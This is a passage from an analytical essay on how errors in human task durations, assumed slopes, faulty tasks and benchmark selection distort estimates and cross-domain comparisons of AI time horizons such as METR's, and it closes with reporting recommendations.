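e^(1/(β√(n × score × (1 − score))))

The table applies this to 100 tasks of 20 minutes each.

| Score | Time horizon, slope 0.6 | Time horizon, slope 1.2 | One standard error, slope 0.6 |
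|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Factor of 1.4 |
| 80% | 3.4 hours | 63 minutes | Factor of 1.5 |
| 95% | 45 hours | 3.9 hours | Factor of 2.1 |
| 99% | 706 hours | 15 hours | Factor of 5.3 |

A model that scores 99% on 100 tasks has failed only one. If it had failed two, its estimated horizon with a slope of 0.6 would have been 219 hours instead of 706. Estimates from low scores are just as sensitive. A model that solves one task in 100 would have an estimated horizon of about half a second, although it attempted no task shorter than 20 minutes.

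Even when task durations vary widely, the horizon estimated from a high score depends heavily on the slope. On the benchmark whose tasks run from 1 minute to 16 hours, a score of 95% implies a horizon of 28 hours with a slope of 1.2 and 181 hours with a slope of 0.6, both well beyond the longest task.

Faulty tasks matter most for the highest scores. In its January note, METR warned that they could hold a benchmark's best scores at 98%, so that every model's 99% time horizon would be estimated as zero. To measure that horizon properly, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of durations, with well under 1% of them faulty. Models stuck at 98% could also all appear to have the same 50% horizon, however much they differ. On the 20-minute benchmark with a slope of 0.6, that horizon would be 219 hours.

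A score of exactly 100% gives no finite estimate of the horizon, because a longer horizon always fits better, but it does give a lower bound. If a model solves all 100 tasks, its true success rate is at least 97%, with 95% confidence. That puts its horizon above about 6 hours if the slope is 1.2 and above about 110 hours if the slope is 0.6.

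## How these assumptions distort comparisons between domains

Analysts estimate time horizons in several fields mainly to compare them, for example to learn whether AI is further along in mathematics than in law, and whether it is improving equally fast in both. In METR's January 2026 note, time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. An error that affects both fields equally cancels out of such a ratio, but errors that differ between fields can make a gap appear where none exists or hide a real one.

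### Constant, stretched and random errors

A constant error does the least harm because it doesn't change the slope or the doubling time. It only makes forecasts early or late by a fixed amount. If every estimated duration in a field is a third of the true one and the doubling time is 4 months, forecasts are about six months late. At that rate, even a factor of 63, the middle of METR's range for visual computer work, is only two years of progress.

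An error that grows or shrinks with task length also changes the apparent speed of progress. The formula for squeezed estimates applies to time horizons as well:

estimated time horizon = a × (true time horizon)^c

If each true doubling of task length looks like c doublings, the estimated doubling time is the true one divided by c. The fitted slope is also divided by c, so the curve predicts every success and failure exactly as well as it would with correct durations. An analyst therefore can't detect the error from the models' results and can find it only by timing people.

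WeirdML's doubling time, for example, is 4.8 months with the language models' estimated durations and 5.7 months with durations adjusted to the creator's estimates. If the creator's estimates are right, c is 5.7/4.8, or about 1.2, and a hundredfold difference in human time appears as a 240-fold difference in the language models' estimates.

Other sources of durations have other exponents. Suppose AI improves equally fast in four fields, with a true doubling time of 6 months, and an analyst uses a different source in each:

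| Source of durations | Exponent c | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Time bands like those of SWE-bench Verified | 2.5 | 2.4 months |
| First-solve times, with 1,000 solvers on a 30-minute problem and 10 on a 10-hour one | 1.5 | 4.0 months |
| Language models' estimates, as on WeirdML | 1.2 | 5.1 months |
| Durations inferred from models' results by the method of Liu and colleagues | 0.81 | 7.4 months |

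There is little evidence for these exponents. The exponent for time bands comes from six timed tasks, and the one for first-solve times comes from an invented contest. But all the exponents are plausible, and using them makes progress look three times as fast in the field with time bands as in the field with inferred durations.

Random errors flatten the curve, because some tasks that the analyst lists as short are really long, and models fail them. On a benchmark with a narrow range of task lengths, random errors can also make that range look wider. Suppose that 80% of the tasks really take between 20 minutes and 3 hours, with a median of 1 hour, and that the estimates are as noisy as those of METR's researchers. The estimates then vary much more than the true durations. If both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a task estimated at 10 hours really takes about 2.5 hours on average.

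On this benchmark, a model with a true time horizon of 2 hours would be estimated at about 5 hours 40 minutes, and one with a true time horizon of 30 minutes would be estimated at 11 minutes. A doubling time of 6 months would appear to be 2.4 months. On a suite as wide as METR's, with tasks from 1 second to 30 hours, equally noisy estimates would shorten the apparent doubling time only from 6 months to about 5.5 months.

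### Two fields with the same time horizon

Suppose an analyst has one benchmark in law and one in accounting. Every task takes people 20 minutes, and in both fields a model scores 80% and the true slope is 1.2. The model's true time horizon is therefore 63 minutes in each field.

In law, the analyst uses the right slope but assumes the tasks take people 6 minutes 40 seconds, a third of the true duration, and estimates a time horizon of 21 minutes. In accounting, the analyst uses the right durations but assumes a slope of 0.6, half the true value, and estimates a time horizon of 202 minutes. The model's time horizon appears almost ten times longer in accounting than in law, but the whole gap comes from the errors in assumed duration and slope.

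The gap also changes over time. If the true time horizon doubles every 6 months in both fields, the same two mistakes produce these estimates:

| | Score on both | True time horizon | Estimate for law | Estimate for accounting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year earlier | 43% | 16 minutes | 5 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.4 times |
| Now | 80% | 63 minutes | 21 minutes | 3 hours 22 minutes | 9.5 times |
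| A year later | 95% | 4 hours 14 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes | 54 hours | 38 times |

In law, the analyst finds the correct doubling time of 6 months. In accounting, the analyst uses the wrong slope and gets 3 months, half the correct value. Someone reading only the estimates would conclude that AI started out slightly better at accounting than at law and that the gap is growing, although the scores in the two fields are identical every year.

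If the analyst had made both mistakes in the same field, their effects on the time horizon would nearly have cancelled. Durations of 6 minutes 40 seconds and a slope of 0.6 give a time horizon of 67 minutes, close to the true 63, but the doubling time would still be half its true value. So a plausible time horizon, or one that matches METR's figure for the same model, doesn't show that the durations and the slope are right.

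### How large the errors are on METR's suite

Even in software, the field with the best human timings, a strong model's time horizon depends heavily on how analysts treat errors in the durations. METR's correction for noisy durations cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. When all models shared one slope, the cut was only 6%, presumably because noise could no longer flatten this one model's curve. Without the public tasks, the corrected time horizon was between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. METR's 8-hour cap on task lengths made less difference.

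Reasonable choices therefore give the same model a time horizon of anywhere from about 5 to 12 hours in software, METR's own field. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these corrections. A twofold gap in time horizon between software and a field without human timings is too small to be evidence of a real difference.

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026, systematic errors in the human times moved time horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 but hardly changed the doubling times. The factor of 2.3 applies equally to every duration, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. The correction for failed attempts is nearly constant. Even if it raised the weakest model's horizon by 28% and the strongest model's by 47%, it would add only 0.2 doublings to a trend that spans more than 14, from GPT-2's 2 seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

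Benchmarks without human timings lack the features that protect METR's trend from distortion, such as its wide range of task lengths. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors. Suppose it did, and contractors' speed rose steadily with task length, so that those on the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those on the shortest. This would shorten the recorded span of METR's tasks from nearly 17 doublings of human duration to 16, making the estimated doubling time about 6% too long. On a benchmark with tasks from 15 minutes to 4 hours, the same bias would shorten the span from four doublings to three, making the estimated doubling time a third too long.

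METR also fits the slope to results on individual tasks, while an analyst who has only overall scores must assume a slope, which can distort the doubling time. None of ErnestScribbler's variations involved an error of that kind. The reanalysis also began with times that people had recorded for most tasks. It can show that different treatments of those times lead to similar trends, but it provides little evidence about a benchmark where every duration came from a language model or a label.

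METR's recent trend is less certain than its long-run trend because so few of the longest tasks have human timings. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more had them. METR's January note credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low. Overestimating them by a factor of 2 would add at most one doubling to the time horizons of the newest models and none to those of older models.

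### Whose hours they are

Time horizons in different fields may be based on how long tasks take different kinds of people. Suppose a model's time horizon is 1 hour in software and 4 hours in mathematics, both relative to typical professionals. If the analyst takes the mathematics durations from the fastest of 100 solvers, who needs about 12% of the typical time, the mathematics estimate drops to about 29 minutes. The model's horizon then appears to be about half as long in mathematics as in software, although it is four times as long when both are measured against typical professionals.

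The reference person's experience can vary even within a suite. According to METR's page of current measurements, the contractors who attempted its software tasks had more experience than those who attempted its machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. More experienced people probably finish sooner, which would make time horizons on the software tasks look shorter than on the other tasks.

Years of experience aren't a common standard across fields either. A tax lawyer might take ten minutes to answer a question that would take an educated outsider two days of reading, or about 100 times as long if two days means 16 hours of work. In software, METR hires people who have the relevant skills but don't know the project. The closest equivalent in law would be a lawyer with the right specialism who is new to the client's case. An analyst who asks a language model how long "a person" would take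 can't tell which of these people the answer describes.

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls the sample of people behind METR's chart very small and biased towards METR's peers, and he expects that others with different incentives would have been faster. In its January note, METR agrees that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster. The averaging method makes a smaller difference, since an arithmetic mean of successful times would be about 25% higher than METR's geometric mean.

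If METR's contractors were slow, its time horizons for software are too long. This would make software's lead look larger on a chart where another field's durations come from contest winners. It would not change the ranking if every field's durations came from similarly slow contractors.

These differences are large enough that two domains with similar time horizons could really differ by a factor of 10. They are less likely to explain the whole 40- to 100-fold gap for visual computer work, since neither familiarity with a project (5 to 18 times) nor the speed of the fastest of 100 solvers (about 8 times) is enough alone. METR's explanation, poor perception, is also a reason to expect a large gap there.

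### Time horizons beyond the longest task

The longest task differs between benchmarks, so the same model's time horizon may fall within the measured range in one field and far outside it in another. METR's software measurements become unreliable only above 16 hours, but a 2-hour estimate from a benchmark whose longest task takes 30 minutes is already an extrapolation, and readers can't tell this from the estimate alone.

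Adding long tasks to a benchmark narrows the margin of error for the strongest models. The upper end of the margin for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated time horizon on METR's original suite, but 2.3 times on Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks. Few other domains have had their benchmarks extended this way, so the estimates for their strongest models should have wider margins than METR's.

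Faulty questions can make progress appear to plateau as scores near the top of a benchmark. Suppose tasks in two fields take 20 minutes and both fields have a slope of 1.2, but 5% of the questions in the first field are faulty. Scores in that field stop at 95%, which limits the time horizon to 3.9 hours without a correction. Scores in the second field can reach 99%, which gives 15 hours. The faulty questions therefore make AI seem to have stalled in the first field while advancing in the second.

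Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve may change shape for longer tasks. If it flattens at 10 hours in one field and at 100 in another, extending the same curve in both produces a false difference between them.

### Which benchmarks get analysed

In its January note, METR admits that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one to two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but accepts that this selection could still bias the results. Its tasks must also be marked automatically, and developers can train models on any task that a program can mark. METR thinks it is hard to write such tasks without overestimating how well models do on real work.

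The fields that analysts can study therefore tend to be those where AI training works best. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both fields, and answers in them are easy to check. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up where checking is harder. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models fell short of people when scoring philosophical arguments.

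The method also filters out some benchmarks. An analyst can't calculate a time horizon if success doesn't fall as human duration rises, as happens on SWE-Lancer when price is used as the proxy for duration. A chart that leaves such benchmarks out shows only fields where the method worked, so readers may think it works everywhere.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) predicts time horizons by converting models' capability scores to METR's scale, then compares the predictions with data on how AI performs on work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the predicted time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's data implied. Naam argues that automatic marking selects clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work.

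That is probably part of the reason, but the 80% level magnifies other differences. If two sets of tasks had the same 50% time horizon but slopes of 0.84 and 0.5, their 80% time horizons would differ by a factor of 3. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.84, this alone would cut the 80% time horizon to about a fifth of its value.

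Comparing different models also inflates the gap. When Naam used a prediction of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 1, 2026, the ratios rose to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, about four times as large as with matched models.

Selection can also work in the other direction. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 text-based tasks that language models could address, drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers provided over 60,000 evaluations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half. By contrast, Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a time horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's suite.

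If success falls with duration at all, the 50% time horizon for these workplace tasks must have been longer than an hour and a half, at least 14 times Claude 3 Opus's horizon in software. Models may be much better at office work than at programming, but the gap could also come from how the tasks were chosen and graded, and these numbers aren't enough to tell which. Mertens and colleagues selected tasks within reach of language models, while METR selected mostly tasks beyond them. Workers judging a text may also accept results that an automatic test would reject.

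### What agreement between fields shows

Despite these differences, METR reports similar exponential trends across fields, though the absolute time horizons differ. Some critics had expected the exponential trend not to extend beyond software, and a reader commenting on *Against the METR graph* thought these results from METR's follow-up had probably proved them wrong.

Witkin replied in the same discussion on Transformer that the other benchmarks had too many correlated sources of error to support METR's result. Annotators had guessed many of the durations, the tasks were similarly unrealistic, and AI companies were training models for all of these benchmarks. Witkin concluded that the chart should not change anyone's view of the speed of AI progress, beyond showing that AI is improving at software engineering.

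Agreement between fields is stronger corroboration than this reply suggests. If every guessed duration in a field is too long or too short by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. A false agreement would require errors that vary with task length by just the right amount in each field. There is no obvious reason for such errors to match when the durations come from contractors, security professionals and language models. Yet recent doubling times for software, hacking and machine-learning tasks from these sources all lie between about 3 and 6 months.

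Training models for a benchmark doesn't by itself make the measurements wrong. If developers train models for every field on the chart and the models get better at those tasks, the trend is real for those tasks. It may be a poor guide to fields that developers don't train for, which is a reason to narrow the conclusion but keep the measurements.

But the way developers make benchmarks could produce similar doubling times across fields, even without reliable data on how long the tasks take people. Suppose developers in every field write tasks slightly beyond current models, and the best score rises from 10% to 90% in two years before they replace the benchmark. The odds of success rise 81-fold, or 6.3 doublings. An analyst who treats all the tasks as equally long and assumes a slope of 1 will get a doubling time of 3.8 months in every field, whether the tasks take people ten minutes or ten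 days.

That figure is close to the 3.6 months reported after METR's latest update, and the analyst could get it from a benchmark made of riddles. The rise in scores would still be evidence of progress, since models that weren't improving would have stayed at 10%. But the number of months would come from the assumed slope and the lifetime of the benchmark, so agreement between domains estimated this way would add almost nothing to METR's measurement.

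The workplace study shows how much can depend on the slope. Mertens and colleagues found that success on the hour-and-a-half tasks rose from about 60% to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Taking 70% as the later score, an analyst could report either of these trends:

| Assumed slope | Time horizon in mid-2024 | Time horizon in the third quarter of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84, as in METR's suite | 2.4 hours | 4.1 hours | 20 months |
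| 0.2 | 11 hours | 104 hours | 4.7 months |

Progress on workplace tasks looks far slower than in software with METR's slope, but about as fast with the gentler slope. The gentler slope is more realistic because human duration only weakly predicted success on these tasks, but that weak relationship also makes the time horizon a poor summary of what the models can do. Mertens and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting and forecasting success rates. If recent trends continue, they expect models to reach success rates of 88 to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, where success means minimally sufficient quality.

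The agreement among software, hacking and machine learning deserves some weight because analysts got the task durations in different ways and fitted curves to results on individual tasks. It is evidence about computer work that programs can check. Adding ten more fields to the chart would strengthen the case only if at least some of them had human timings or fitted slopes of their own.

Similar doubling times across domains also don't imply similar time horizons. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. As an extreme example, its January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. For robotics, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best measure of how hard a task is.

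### What an analyst should report

Readers can judge a comparison only if they can see which parts of it come from measurements. For each field, an analyst should publish:

- the source of the human durations, the share that people recorded against a clock, and the kind of person they refer to
- the shortest and longest durations, with any time horizon beyond the longest task given only as a lower bound
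- the slope, whether it comes from a fit or an assumption, and the time horizon and doubling time at half and twice that slope
- the doubling time with the durations moderately stretched and squeezed
- the raw scores, the standard for success, the number of attempts and the token budget, with per-task results if they exist
- the rule for choosing benchmarks, including those that gave no usable time horizon

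Comparisons between fields should use the same models, or at least models with similar release dates. If the newest model in one field is a year older than in another, the comparison mixes differences between fields with a year of progress. With time horizons doubling every 4 months, that year alone creates an eightfold gap.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing more than the point where each curve crosses 50%. In one of their charts, each line shows models' chance of success at a fixed task length, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, plotted against the models' release dates. Lines that are far apart indicate that the time a task takes humans predicts models' success well. On METR's data, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly touch, so a jump from one of those time horizons to the other reflects little change in success. A chart like this for each field would show whether a tenfold gap in time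 horizons reflects a large or small difference in success.

They also suggest plotting models' abilities directly when human time is a poor predictor. This gives up the convenience of measuring in hours, but avoids assigning a misleading number of hours to a real improvement. The plot still can't show whether models are better, relative to people, at law than at accounting.

In the law and accounting example, the analyst could have prevented the mistake by reporting a range for each estimate. Allowing for durations that were three times too short or too long would have given a range of 7 to 63 minutes for law. Trying slopes from 0.6 to 1.2 would have given 63 to 202 minutes for accounting. Since the two ranges meet at 63 minutes, a reader could have seen that the gap might be zero.
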